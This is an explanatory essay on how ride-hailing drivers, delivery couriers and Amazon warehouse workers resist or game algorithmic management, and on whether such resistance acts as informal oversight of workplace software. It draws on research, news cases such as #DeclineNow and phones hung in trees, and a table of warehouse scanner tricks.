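# Worker resistance to algorithmic management as informal oversight of deployed AI

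## Algorithmic management and the idea of resistance as oversight

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay, reward or dismiss workers, as a manager would. Most people meet it through ride-hailing and food delivery, where an app offers the worker each job and sets the price. Warehouses, call centres and content-moderation contractors also use it, and it is spreading to ordinary firms. Minotakis (2026), in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, cites a European Commission report which estimates that up to a quarter of companies used it by 2023, mainly for surveillance and evaluation, and that adoption would then grow by 3 to 6 percent a year.

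Many workers resist algorithmic management by evading the systems, feeding them misleading data, refusing their instructions or contesting their decisions, alone or together. Employers have good reason to see much of this as shirking or cheating, and some of it is. But a courier who ignores the app's route may also know something about the street that the company does not. If that knowledge reaches someone who can change the software, the resistance has worked as an informal oversight channel, meaning that, outside any official mandate, it has brought evidence of a system's faults to someone able to act on it.

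### Six functions

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research from several disciplines and found employers using algorithms in six ways. Employers direct work by restricting and recommending, evaluate it by recording and rating, and enforce discipline by replacing and rewarding. The examples below all come from this review.

| Function | What it involves | Example |
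|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Showing workers only some information, or allowing only some actions | A hospital's software limited pharmacy assistants' requests to load the stock robot, so as to serve patients waiting for prescriptions |
| Recommending | Steering workers towards the choice the employer prefers | Crisis Text Line, a helpline, moved messages containing "ibuprofen" up its volunteers' queue, because the word predicted an emergency far better than "suicide" did |
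| Recording | Logging behaviour in fine detail, often in real time | Handheld scanners in a warehouse tracked lateness and fruitless searches of bins, and a persistently low score alerted a manager |
| Rating | Scoring workers from customer reviews and other data, or predicting how they will perform | Care.com gave more prominent profiles to carers who kept a high star rating and answered 75 percent of messages within 24 hours |
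| Replacing | Removing workers and recruiting substitutes quickly | Ride-hailing platforms deactivated drivers with low passenger ratings and acceptance rates |
| Rewarding | Giving more work, pay or flexibility to those who comply | Uber and the delivery platform Caviar immediately offered more work and higher pay to workers who accepted their assignments |

Some of these systems do their job well. Crisis Text Line cut its response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. The savings can also be large. The parcel company UPS calculated that saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million.

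Assembly lines set the pace of work, and rulebooks governed promotion and dismissal, before algorithms did. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ from these earlier controls in how much data they capture, how fast they respond and how little workers can see of them. Workers see little partly because companies keep the systems secret. Many workers also lack the training to understand them, and even specialists may be unable to explain a particular output of a machine-learning system. Where software has entirely replaced the supervisor, a worker who thinks a penalty is wrong may have nobody to ask.

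### Whose standard?

An algorithm's objective is what its designers tuned it to increase or reduce, such as deliveries per hour. Objectives usually rest on a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. To measure safe driving, for instance, Amazon installed AI cameras in delivery vans to flag apparent lapses. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) reports that the cameras frequently penalised drivers in situations that were not dangerous or not the driver's fault, and that some drivers responded by driving over-cautiously.

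A misaligned objective is one that departs from a stated standard, so an argument about misalignment has to specify whose standard it uses. The obvious candidate is the employer's own goal. If Amazon wants safe driving, a camera that penalises a driver for somebody else's mistake doesn't serve that goal, and the company benefits from hearing about it. But a system can also be judged by workers' pay and safety, by its effects on third parties such as passengers, patients and other road users, or by the law. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) reports that British Uber drivers sued in the Dutch courts in 2020, alleging that the company's firing algorithm breached Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions.

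A system can do exactly what its owner wants and still fail all of the other three standards. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe the dispatch software of China's two largest food-delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. Its creators say it shortens delivery times and gives the companies an edge over competitors. Riders have shown that it also sends them on dangerous routes to save time, including the wrong way down one-way streets. A rider who follows such a route risks a crash, breaks traffic law and endangers oncoming traffic, but an engineer who checked the software against its delivery-time target would find it working.

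The standards can also conflict. The hospital's restriction on its pharmacy robot helped waiting patients but intensified the assistants' work. An assistant who found a way around the restriction would be giving accurate evidence about workload, but the hospital might still be right to keep it.

### What formal oversight can miss

Formal oversight means checks with an official mandate, such as internal audits, human review of individual decisions, inspections, regulators and courts. Unlike workers, who rarely see their employer's full data or code, a court can order a company to produce its records. Formal procedure can also be fairer than a sympathetic manager. Kellogg and colleagues cite research by Corporaal, Windwehr and Lehdonvirta in which employers who settled disputes through personal relationships sometimes followed due process less closely than those who used algorithmic systems.

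Audits and inspections will probably still leave gaps, because they cover only particular days or a sample of a system's decisions, and a company can retune its software in between. Reviewers also tend to work from data that the system itself collected. If a warehouse worker is slowed down by a shelf that a colleague stocked wrongly, and the scanner has no field for that, a reviewer will see only a slow worker in the log. Kellogg and colleagues add that errors become harder to check as the amount of data grows, and that workers who do not know what their employer records about them cannot correct it.

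Internal overseers also depend on the deployer, the organisation that runs the system. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out that in-house AI ethicists are employees under pressure to prove their value to the firm, and that management usually decides whether a reported harm counts as one. By their account, Google removed Timnit Gebru, a co-lead of its Ethical AI team, in 2020 after she submitted for review a paper critical of a type of language model central to the company's search business. That dispute concerned research rather than the management of workers, but an internal auditor who finds that a profitable dispatch rule is hurting drivers also works for the company that profits from the rule.

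The contrary hypothesis is that people who live under a system all day detect its faults earlier than any of these checks. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan lean toward this view, arguing that workers whose jobs are governed by an algorithm are often the first to identify harms. The Uber drivers' lawsuit brought together more than a thousand dismissals going back two years. Drivers had complained to the company well before the case reached court, but it did not accept their complaints. DeVrio and colleagues make a similar argument about the public. Twitter users who noticed signs of racial bias in the platform's image-cropping software tested it together, and Twitter changed how it used the software.

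This evidence is only suggestive. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied 25 collective actions reported in the press, but ten of those protested corporate contracts, such as Google's work for the Pentagon, rather than faults in the software that manages workers. DeVrio and colleagues collected 96 documented cases and did not try to assess how effective the responses were. Collections like these include only the suspicions that someone thought worth recording, and they don't count false alarms or faults that an auditor caught first.

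### Exit, voice and keeping quiet

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how people respond when an organisation declines. They can leave, which he calls exit, or complain, which he calls voice. In his example of a failing public school, affluent families move to private schools while the parents who remain attend board meetings. *Roger Lowenstein on Albert O. Hirschman and Exit Voice and Loyalty* (2025) applies the idea to an unhappy employee, who can take the matter to the boss or quit.

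Leaving and complaining can each alert management to a problem, but they interfere with each other. Psych Safety's summary of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* notes that the people who care most about quality are apparently the most likely to leave first, and would also have complained most effectively. Organisations that suppress both responses largely lose both ways to recover.

Platform workers can have little influence whether they quit or complain. Quitting may be easy, but Kellogg and colleagues report that many labour platforms have three times as many contractors as clients, so one departure does the company little harm. A worker who complains may be typing into an interface with no manager behind it.

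Hirschman, quoted in strategy+business' *Exit strategies*, wrote that voice is the only way dissatisfied members can react when they cannot leave. Covert resistance looks like a counterexample. The worker stays and says nothing but departs from the software's instructions, for example by taking another route, logging off to avoid a long trip or starting over with a new account. DeVrio and colleagues connect conduct like this with "everyday resistance", a term for the ordinary tactics of people who have little power. Covert resistance is a poor signal, often deliberately, because management can punish workarounds it can see. But it still leaves traces in the data the software collects.

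Some covert resistance makes the data worse for everybody else. Kellogg and colleagues describe freelancers who asked clients to guarantee a high rating as a term of the contract, and they think such bargaining partly explains why ratings on online labour markets are so inflated. This is a form of gaming, because it raises a proxy metric without improving what the metric is meant to measure, and the next client learns less from the ratings.

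### The machine shop

Workers were gaming management's metrics long before software produced them. In the mid-1940s the sociologist Donald Roy spent eleven months as a machinist in a steel-processing mill that paid piece rates, a set amount per unit produced. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019) recounts how machinists there held down their output to keep the rate favourable, even though this immediately reduced their pay. They feared what economists call the ratchet effect, in which targets tend to rise once workers show they can beat them. They also eased off when they had earned enough and the next target looked out of reach. Anyone relying on the mill's production record would have underestimated how much the machinists could produce, and the record did not explain why they held back.

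Observers knew that workers in such shops restricted output, but they disagreed about why. Elton Mayo, whose work shaped the "human relations" school of management, attributed this to sentiment. Roy argued that it was rational, given the limited information the machinists had. He conceded that this did not explain why they sometimes raced for no economic reason and sometimes slowed down when they could safely have earned more.

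Michael Burawoy took a job in the same shop about thirty years later and formed a less heroic view of beating the system. Workers there played a game they called "making out", which meant producing above 100 percent of quota to earn incentive pay. In a description quoted by Minotakis, Burawoy says some operators were satisfied with 125 percent, while others were in a foul mood below 140, the ceiling everyone recognised. Foremen helped them reach these levels. Burawoy concluded that playing the game gave workers a stake in its rules. They competed with one another for the easier machines and took the quota for granted.

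This result makes it harder to treat resistance as oversight, because a satisfying workaround can relieve discontent that might otherwise have led to a complaint. The result may not fully apply today. Burawoy said in an interview (Varela, 2019) that the argument of his 1979 book, *Manufacturing Consent*, fitted a part of the economy with strong trade unions, and that this arrangement had more or less disappeared in the 1980s. Minotakis adds that the machinists knew the rules they were playing by, whereas couriers who try to outguess a dispatch algorithm do not.

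### From a fault to a correction

For covert resistance to work as oversight, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone who works under the system notices a fault.
2. That person's conduct changes.
3. Somebody else observes the change.
4. The observer interprets it correctly.
5. The observer, or someone the observer tells, has both the power and a reason to act.

In Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's own, shorter model of harm reporting, workers or ethicists identify a harm, management decides how to treat it, and a response follows. That model begins with a report. Covert resistance produces no report, so someone must notice the resistance and interpret it, and the information can be lost at either step. These losses compound. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about one fault in three would be corrected.

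Someone other than the employer, such as a union, a researcher or a journalist, may spot the pattern. The Uber drivers went to court after the company had declined to treat their dismissals as a harm. But the employer usually has the data, and how it interprets the data depends on what it already believes about its workers.

Kellogg and colleagues describe a study by Pachidi and others of a telecommunications company that used a machine-learning model to recommend which customers salespeople should pursue, without showing them why. The recommendations often conflicted with the salespeople's own judgement, and because they lived on commission, they had a reason to care whether the model was right. They pretended to comply, the disagreement grew into open conflict, and the company eventually dismissed many of them. The model may have been better at picking customers, with the salespeople protecting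 their habits, or it may have been worse. The dismissals could not show which was true, but comparing sales from the model's picks with sales from the salespeople's own picks might have.

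## How drivers and couriers work around dispatch and pay algorithms

Ride-hailing drivers and delivery couriers discuss their tactics in public forums, so their workarounds are among the best documented. Most are independent contractors who are formally free to refuse any job. Their tactics usually make use of that freedom and respond to how little the app shows them before they have to decide.

### What the app does

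The details vary by company and city, but a job typically goes through these steps:

1. The platform gathers waiting customers and free workers in short cycles and decides who gets which offer. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026) describes a version in which the decision depends on a predicted probability that each driver will accept each trip.
2. The worker sees an offer, which may leave out something important. DoorDash couriers see a guaranteed minimum, and according to DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works* the total may turn out higher. Uber has run a rewards scheme in which only higher-tier drivers who accepted at least 85 percent of requests could see a trip's duration and direction in advance.
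3. A timer starts. If the worker doesn't accept in time, the platform offers the job to someone else.
4. The platform records the response. Uber calculates acceptance over a rolling window of recent requests, so accepting a trip raises the rate only if an old refusal drops out. It counts cancellations separately, and Uber has required drivers to keep them at or below 4 percent to earn rewards.
5. If nobody takes the job, the pay may rise. Instacart adds a "Pay Boost" to orders that stay unaccepted for a while, as *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025) notes. Ride-hailing apps use surge pricing, which raises fares where requests outrun the supply of drivers.
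6. The platform can deactivate the worker's account. Williams and Rani (2026), in *Resilience through resistance*, a synthesis by two researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), report that this had happened to 19 percent of the taxi drivers and 15 percent of the delivery workers in the ILO's surveys.

Uber has since given drivers more information in some places. Its Upfront Fares, launched in some US cities in 2021, show the estimated fare and the drop-off point before the driver accepts a trip. But Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) adds that these fares don't depend on time and distance rates alone, so drivers may find it harder to tell how Uber calculated them.

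Drivers routinely refuse offers, and platforms plan for this. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026) simulates drivers whose acceptance rates match Lyft's data. One driver in ten has a baseline 10 percent chance of accepting an offer, and another three in ten have a baseline 30 percent chance. The paper attributes the variation to unobserved factors such as earnings targets. A platform can therefore see refusals and send offers to more willing drivers without finding out what the others object to.

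### Guessing the rules

Workers who want to do better than accept the first job offered have to guess how the app assigns jobs and sets pay. In the ILO's surveys, 28 percent of taxi drivers and 33 percent of delivery workers belonged to social media groups about platform work, where members trade tips on busy areas, bonuses and app failures. At Urban Company, an Indian platform for beauty and home services, workers posted screenshots of their earnings in different zones to work out together how the algorithm set their pay.

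Workers who guess well about how the algorithms work gain better timing and positioning. Their effort is also a sign of how little the companies explain. But their conclusions can easily be wrong. DoorDash says that its promotions vary between couriers, partly according to how new they are, so two couriers who compare screenshots may be subject to different rules.

*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, examined this guesswork among Uber drivers. The researchers collected about 980,000 posts from the forum Uberpeople.net, dated from January 2015 to August 2021. They kept the 21,047 that contained both a word about algorithmic management, such as "surge", and a word about resistance, such as "cherry pick". They then used software to sort these posts into topics. They also held 22 interviews with 18 American drivers and checked their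 conclusions with a panel of 15.

The study groups what drivers do into "self-optimizing, distancing, and confronting practices". According to the study, a driver's capacity for each depends, roughly, on their knowledge of the algorithm, their alternatives in the market and their ways of making themselves heard. Drivers also keep reassessing their tactics. When one stops working, some drivers look for another and others leave.

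### Turning down trips

The obvious response to a bad offer is to decline it. One interviewee refused pickups at a bar after learning to dread its customers. Drivers in studies that Williams and Rani review rejected pooled rides, in which strangers share a car, because they expected these rides to bring bad ratings. Declining spares a driver a poorly paid or unpleasant trip but leads to more unpaid waiting and a lower acceptance rate.

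Such refusals may have more to do with pay than with what the app hides. One driver, who worked full-time for Uber from 2015 to 2021, at first did not mind that the app hid destinations, because the fares were good enough. He began to object after Uber cut fares. An engineer who saw him avoiding trips after that might have blamed the hidden destinations, when the more basic problem was the pay.

*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied a natural experiment in which Lyft gave drivers clearer information about their share of the fare. A measure of drivers' selectiveness then rose by about 2 percent, and their cancellation rate for accepted trips rose by 0.6 percent. Drivers also changed where they worked. These effects were small, and the paper concludes that the change was a resounding success for Lyft overall. The change concerned earnings rather than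 destinations, but the results weaken the argument that informed drivers would refuse so many trips that the service would suffer.

Companies have a legitimate worry about selective refusal, because passengers can lose out. When Uber gave California drivers destinations in advance and stopped counting acceptance rates towards their rewards, it reminded them that refusing trips solely to avoid particular neighbourhoods broke its rules and state law. A refusal leaves the same record whether the driver wants to avoid a long empty drive back or the people who live in the neighbourhood.

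The tactics on the Uber forum vary widely. Uber let drivers filter for trips towards a chosen destination at most twice a day. One driver explained that switching the filter off a few minutes before arrival kept the use from counting. That looks like a workaround to gain more control over where the day ends. Another driver recommended hiding from passengers until the five-minute timer ran out and then collecting the no-show fee. This is gaming at the passenger's expense, and it mainly shows that the fee is easy to abuse.

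### Several apps and staged shortages

Platform workers generally earn nothing between jobs, so many keep more than one app open and take the best offer. Williams and Rani describe delivery workers in China who worked for several platforms at once and used several phones to collect several bonuses. Workers spend less time waiting this way, but each platform records only that they refused an offer or went offline, not that a better offer arrived on another app.

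It is hard to say how common these methods are. Williams and Rani, citing a 2025 paper by Chen and others, say that up to 40 percent of drivers use bots or register a vehicle on multiple devices to compare rides. But they list that paper's method as a game-theory model, so Chen and others may not have surveyed drivers to get the figure.

Some drivers also manipulate surge pricing by agreeing to log out together. The app registers a shortage and raises the price, and they log back in to collect it. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) includes this tactic among 30 cases of collective action gathered from forums, news reports and research. The tactic reveals a weakness by the company's own standard. Surge pricing is supposed to bring drivers to places that lack them, but the software counts logged-in drivers, so a staged shortage can also raise prices. Passengers pay the higher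 fares, though drivers may feel that they are only recovering what earlier fare cuts took from them.

The full-time driver who had stopped tolerating hidden destinations also learned to exploit surge pricing. He looked for advice in private groups because, he said, drivers kept useful tips off the open forum, where the companies had people reading. He would wait near a place where he expected a surge and open the app only once it began. This earned him a decent income for a while. Then surges stopped appearing when he expected them, which he attributed to changes in Uber's software. He couldn't find another method that worked, and he gave up driving.

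Workers may also log off as an ordinary strike, without planning to return an hour later for a higher fare. In the Leeds Index, a database of protests by platform workers, strikes and log-offs made up 38 percent of the protests recorded up to January 2020.

### The #DeclineNow campaign

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos met in 2015 while waiting for Uber passengers at an airport in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley. As Uber's rates fell, they tried other apps, including DoorDash. They noticed that when one DoorDash courier declined an order, the platform seemed to offer it to the next for slightly more. They reasoned that couriers could set their own minimum wage if enough of them refused the worst orders.

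In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow and urged members to refuse any offer under $7. According to Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), the group had 40,000 members by April 2021, when the lowest offers were $3. Levy rejected about 99 percent of the offers he saw. DoorDash encouraged couriers to accept at least 70 percent by offering "Top Dasher" status.

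The founders' guess about the software holds up fairly well. DoorDash now says that base pay starts at $2 and is higher for offers that are "less popular with Dashers", although it doesn't say how much a single refusal adds. Sigg and colleagues report a similar case at Deliveroo, quoting James Farrar, a British gig-work activist, who refused one job for 90 minutes in 2023 and watched the offer rise from £6.04 to £9.20 while a customer was presumably waiting for the meal.

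It is much less clear whether the campaign raised pay. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports an informal test in which couriers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who declined selectively earned $21.15. Each figure covers a little over nine hours of work, and nobody appears to have controlled for place, time of day or experience. Selective couriers could also earn more simply by leaving the bad orders to others, even if the campaign had no effect on what DoorDash paid. Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure the campaign's impact.

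DoorDash said that couriers were always free to refuse orders but that coordinated refusals slowed deliveries. It also didn't show the full amount of large tips on the offer screen. The company told couriers that this spread valuable orders more fairly. KQED reports a blunter explanation, that too many couriers kept declining orders without high tips.

Some couriers disliked the campaign too. Amy Lee, a courier near Dallas, objected that a single $7 minimum made little sense across regions with different costs and numbers of orders. She also accused the group of humiliating people who disagreed. Moderators suspended members who questioned the minimum. One moderator, Josie Lindström, said she had suspended hundreds before she left over what she called a toxic atmosphere.

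While a Bloomberg reporter watched, Levy started to decline a $3.50 Chick-fil-A delivery. The app required him to choose a reason from a list, and he pointed out that low pay was not on it. DoorDash could still count his refusal, and perhaps raise the pay because of it, but he couldn't use the form to report why he refused.

### When joining pays

Sigg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the campaign. One order arrives at each time step, and the platform offers it to a random idle courier for base pay *r*. Campaign members refuse offers below a threshold *τ*, while other couriers accept any offer. Each refusal raises the pay by *δ*, and the platform then offers the order to a random idle courier again, possibly the same one. A courier who accepts is busy for *b* steps.

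A member therefore gets an order only if the platform picks members every single time until the pay reaches the threshold. If members make up a share *q* of the idle couriers, the probability of this is

*q*^(*Z* + 1), where *Z* = (*τ* − *r*)/*δ*

and *Z* is the number of refusals needed. The paper uses a base pay of $4, a threshold of $7 and a rise of 25 cents per refusal, so *Z* is 12 and the platform must pick members 13 times running. If half of the idle couriers are members, this happens about once in 8,000 orders. If 90 percent are, it happens about a quarter of the time. Otherwise a non-member takes the order, along with whatever increase the members' refusals have already produced.

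The result depends heavily on how many couriers are competing. When there are enough orders to keep every courier busy (in the model, when the number of couriers *N* is at most *b*), a member who becomes free has no rivals, and the platform keeps offering that person the same order until it pays $7. With *n* orders an hour, members then earn *n*(*τ* − *r*)/*b* more per hour than non-members, however few others join. At the paper's values of 60 orders an hour and 30 minutes per delivery, the difference is $6 an hour.

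When there are more couriers than the orders require, joining pays only if enough others join and the surplus is small. A rough calculation from the model's equations, using the same values and costs of 60 cents a mile, suggests that if half of all couriers join, membership remains worthwhile up to a surplus of perhaps 40 to 50 percent. Once there are about twice as many couriers as needed, staying out pays better even if nearly everyone else has joined, because a courier who stays out hardly ever has to wait for work and still collects part of the increase.

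The paper proves that the campaign always raises the average courier's earnings, but in a crowded market the members bear the cost and non-members get much of the benefit. Markets are often crowded. One study that Sigg and colleagues cite counted between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. This makes the group's harshness easier to understand. "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work," Lindström told Bloomberg. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, said that such campaigns are hard to hold together without some consequence for defectors. She also pointed out that DoorDash kept using bonuses to attract new couriers who knew nothing about the campaign.

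Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts, which would reduce the surplus each hour but leave fewer members on duty to refuse orders. In their simulations, shifts work better when the group is large. They assume throughout that customers never give up and that the platform never changes its rule. The 60 orders an hour are an estimate, and the 25 cents come from couriers' forum reports.

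#DeclineNow suggests that base pay is too low. In the model, a $4 order involves six miles of driving at a cost of $3.60, which leaves the courier 40 cents for half an hour's work. That is plainly inadequate by the couriers' standard. DoorDash could answer that costs differ, that a courier already heading in the right direction may be glad of the order, and that raising the price until somebody accepts is a reasonable way to find them. This defence works only if the people who accept know their own costs, which new couriers may not.

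### The phones in the trees

In the summer of 2020, smartphones began to appear in trees outside Whole Foods shops and Amazon delivery stations around Chicago. A photographer found some in Evanston, Illinois, on 29 August. The Star's *Amazon drivers are hanging smartphones in trees to get more work* (2020) carried Bloomberg's explanation.

Amazon Flex is an app through which drivers deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. It awarded some jobs partly by distance from the pickup point and could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, so a phone in a tree by the shop door received an offer before a driver parked a block away. Participating drivers synced their own phones with those in the tree, waited nearby, and used software to constantly monitor Amazon's dispatch network. Other drivers believed that an intermediary was running the scheme. Roberts (2020) reports in *The bizarre reason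 Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees* that a person familiar with the scheme estimated that the organiser took $8 of the $18 hourly pay, and that some of the drivers may have lacked the required documents.

Competition was fierce because the pandemic had cut demand for Uber and Lyft rides. In June, Amazon had told Flex drivers not to linger in Whole Foods car parks. Other drivers complained that someone was manipulating the system, and in August Amazon promised by email to investigate. Bloomberg published its first report on 1 September. Within days, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*, drivers several miles from the shops were getting more offers, and the phones at one Chicago-area site were gone. Amazon would not say whether it had changed anything.

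The scheme mostly gave some drivers an edge over others. It created no additional deliveries, so every job it won was taken from another driver, and an organiser may have kept much of the gain. But it did expose a narrow fault in dispatch. The software used a phone's position to estimate how soon a driver could collect an order, so a difference of a few yards could determine who got work, even though it made almost no difference to when the groceries arrived.

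A person familiar with the system told Bloomberg that Amazon could correct this by excluding the area right around each shop, but that giving work to drivers further away would lengthen delivery times. Executives had discussed spreading the work when they designed the system and had put speed first, so they did not learn of that trade-off from the phones. A driver in Tennessee who lived next door to a Whole Foods stopped receiving the offers he used to get every morning, though nobody had accused him of anything. Amazon learned more from excluded drivers' complaints and the press coverage than from the phones, since the scheme was designed to escape its notice.

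### Who can afford to refuse

Williams and Rani combined academic studies with ILO surveys from 2017 to 2023 covering taxi, delivery, freelance, online microtask, domestic and beauty work. Open collective action was unusual. About 9 percent of taxi drivers and 3 percent of delivery workers had ever joined a protest, group log-off or similar action. The share among taxi drivers ranged from a third in Morocco and 29 percent in Chile to 0.5 percent in Mexico and none in Uganda. About two-thirds of those who took part said they had not yet got what they wanted.

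Quieter resistance is also easier for some workers than for others. At Urban Company, mainly workers with high ratings turned down poorly paid jobs, because they worried less about the effect on their scores. Workers described managers phoning repeatedly to press them to accept, and in some cases the company blocked their accounts. Others passed unwanted jobs to colleagues through social media, so the work was done without anyone declining it, and the platform's records would show no sign of a problem.

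Not every courier can afford to refuse a low offer, so refusals are an incomplete guide to whether couriers are satisfied with their pay. A courier with savings, a partner's income or a second app can hold out for $7, while one who needs petrol money tonight may take the $3 order. A company that adjusted its pay according to refusals would respond mostly to the first courier and could mistake the second one's acceptance for satisfaction.

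Research on resistance has similar gaps. There is no official list of platform workers to sample at random, so the ILO's interviewers found taxi drivers at petrol stations, airports and shopping malls. They also required at least three months' experience, which leaves out people who quit early. The Uber study includes only forum posts that contained a word associated with resistance, so it can describe tactics in detail but can't be used to estimate how many drivers use them. The researchers recruited interviewees through the forum, advocacy groups and other drivers, so the interviewees are probably more critical of Uber than most drivers.

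Interviews and posts are even weaker evidence of what the software does and whether a tactic raises earnings. For its 2025 report *The Gig Trap*, Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 American platform workers, many of whom feared retaliation, and surveyed another 127 in Texas. It could not independently verify the wages they reported, and none of the seven companies it asked for pay figures supplied them. A driver may sincerely believe that chasing surges works because he remembers the one that did and forgets three that didn't. Checking that belief requires pay records, such as those used in a later audit of Uber's pay.

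## How warehouse workers work around productivity tracking

Warehouse workers can't refuse tasks as easily as drivers can decline offers, because they are usually employees or agency staff who must take the next task on the scanner, and a manager can discipline them for working too slowly. Those who resist productivity tracking therefore mostly do it by changing what the software records.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes these methods in detail at Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses where staff store goods and pack customers' orders. From September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities run by the workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. She read them for two or three hours a week in the first year, and for at least twenty hours a week during two later periods, the last of which ended in June 2022. She also interviewed 16 workers, each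 from a different warehouse, across 12 American states. All had started in the lowest grade, none was a manager, and 13 were in their twenties.

Cheon did not observe work inside a warehouse, partly because a partnership with Amazon would have constrained the research, and she did not have the company's tracking data. Many workers refused to talk to her, some because of their non-disclosure agreements and others because they didn't believe she was independent of Amazon. The two researchers suspect that those who did talk kept some tricks to themselves. Their study is good evidence of how workers understand the tracking and what they do about it, but it can't show how many workers use a trick or how well it works. Amazon has also changed its software since the study. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that a new AI scheduling system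 has caused trouble with managers.

### What the scanner counts

Every item, shelf, workstation and storage crate (a "tote") has a barcode, and so does every worker's badge. Workers scan their badges to log in, and the software then credits them with each scan. A stower, who puts new stock away, scans an item and then the shelf. A picker, who collects the goods customers have ordered, scans a tote, the item's location and the item itself.

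The software turns these scans into several measures. Units per hour, which workers call their "rate", is the number of items they handle in an hour. According to posts in the online communities, the standard for new pickers is over 200 and the expectation in peak season is 420, or one item every eight or nine seconds. Scan-to-scan time is the interval between two scans. One interviewee said that putting a box together should take no more than five seconds. If the interval passes a threshold, which seems to be somewhere between two and five minutes, the software records time off task, and the worker has to explain the gap to a manager. According to one interviewee, more than two hours of unexplained time off task meant instant dismissal.

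In 2019 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses and found similar measures, which its *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes. One indicator recorded "idle time" when a scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more, and another covered gaps of one to ten minutes. A third, the "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. CNIL ruled all three unlawful, but ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) reports that France's highest administrative court reversed that finding in December 2025.

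In its statement on the French case, Amazon said that it collects such data because it needs to know when something has gone wrong, and because people who stow too fast may not inspect the goods or may reach and twist unsafely. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports Amazon's explanation that idle time usually had one of three causes: a technical problem, an employee who needed help with the task, or too many unauthorised breaks. The scanner produces the same reading for all three, and only the last is misconduct, so a supervisor has to find out which it was.

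Much of the work in a warehouse involves no scanning. Amazon calls receiving, stowing, picking and packing "direct" work, which the software tracks closely. "Indirect" work includes restocking stations, clearing away empty totes, preparing batches of orders and training new staff. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees had assumed that the computer tracked everything, until she moved from picking to carrying totes and noticed that nobody was scanning her badge. When she asked her manager about it, he or she explained that managers entered this work by hand.

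Another interviewee, who trained new staff, had to enter a labour code because otherwise the computer would show no activity, even though an hour spent teaching a colleague to stow properly may do more for the warehouse than an hour of stowing. Managers still supervise untracked work by walking round and checking badges. One interviewee had friends in an indirect role whom Amazon fired immediately after catching them in the break room while they were clocked in.

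### The faults that workers report

Nearly all the interviewees said that the tracking often misrepresented their work. One said that when a conveyor belt stopped, her record showed more missed targets because she had nothing to process. Scanners sometimes logged people out halfway through a task. One worker complained that he could lose an hour by clocking out a minute late. Another said that the rate included the 15-minute break, so workers had to speed up afterwards. At 200 items an hour, they would have 50 items to make up.

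The conveyor complaint is the easiest to accept by Amazon's own standard. If the company wants to know how hard somebody works, it learns nothing from the minutes when the belt is stopped. Managers can correct the records of that time, and some do, but workers said that being on good terms with them helped.

The complaint about breaks is harder to judge. Including breaks in the calculation is harmless if Amazon allowed for them when it set the target, but workers often can't check whether it did. Fairwork (2025) describes a British Amazon worker, under the pseudonym Aleah, who has to meet a rate without really knowing how the company calculates it.

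Workers also objected that a popcorn machine counts for no more than a chocolate bar toward their rate. Amazon could reply that easy and awkward items even out over a shift, and according to Cheon and Erickson, the software is supposed to distribute tasks equitably. That defence would be fair if the software does this in practice. A worker who keeps getting the popcorn machines can't prove it from the rate alone, but Amazon could check by comparing the items each worker scanned.

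One interviewee said that managers treated 99.6 percent of the target as underperformance unless they accepted the worker's excuse. On a target of 200 items an hour, this is a shortfall of eight items in a ten-hour shift. A single conveyor stoppage or a run of bulky items could easily account for that, so the measure is too rough to support such a fine distinction. Managers still need a cutoff somewhere, because if they excuse 99.6 percent, they will soon have to decide whether to excuse 99.2.

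### The tricks and the gaps they use

Workers call their methods "tricks". Those in the table all come from Cheon and Erickson's interviews.

| Trick | What the worker does | Gap in the tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Logging out | A picker with a widely spread route logs out for five minutes. The software gives the route to someone else, and the picker logs back in to get another | The rate makes no apparent allowance for walking distance |
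| "Virtual picking" | A picker with a laptop cart prints copies of the shelf and item barcodes and scans them all in one place | A scan of a shelf's barcode counts as proof that the picker went there |
| Batch scanning | A stower with ten identical books scans one book and the shelf ten times, then shelves the whole pile | The software times the scans rather than the shelving |
| "Pick and choose" | A picker collects a large quantity of chocolate bars first, which leaves more time for popcorn machines | Every item counts equally, whatever its size or weight |
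| Menu screen | A picker opens a menu on the workstation's monitor before going to the toilet | Time on the menu screen doesn't count towards the time since the last scan |
| Holding back a scan | A worker gets two items ready, scans one as the break starts and the other on returning | The software measures the break from scan to scan |
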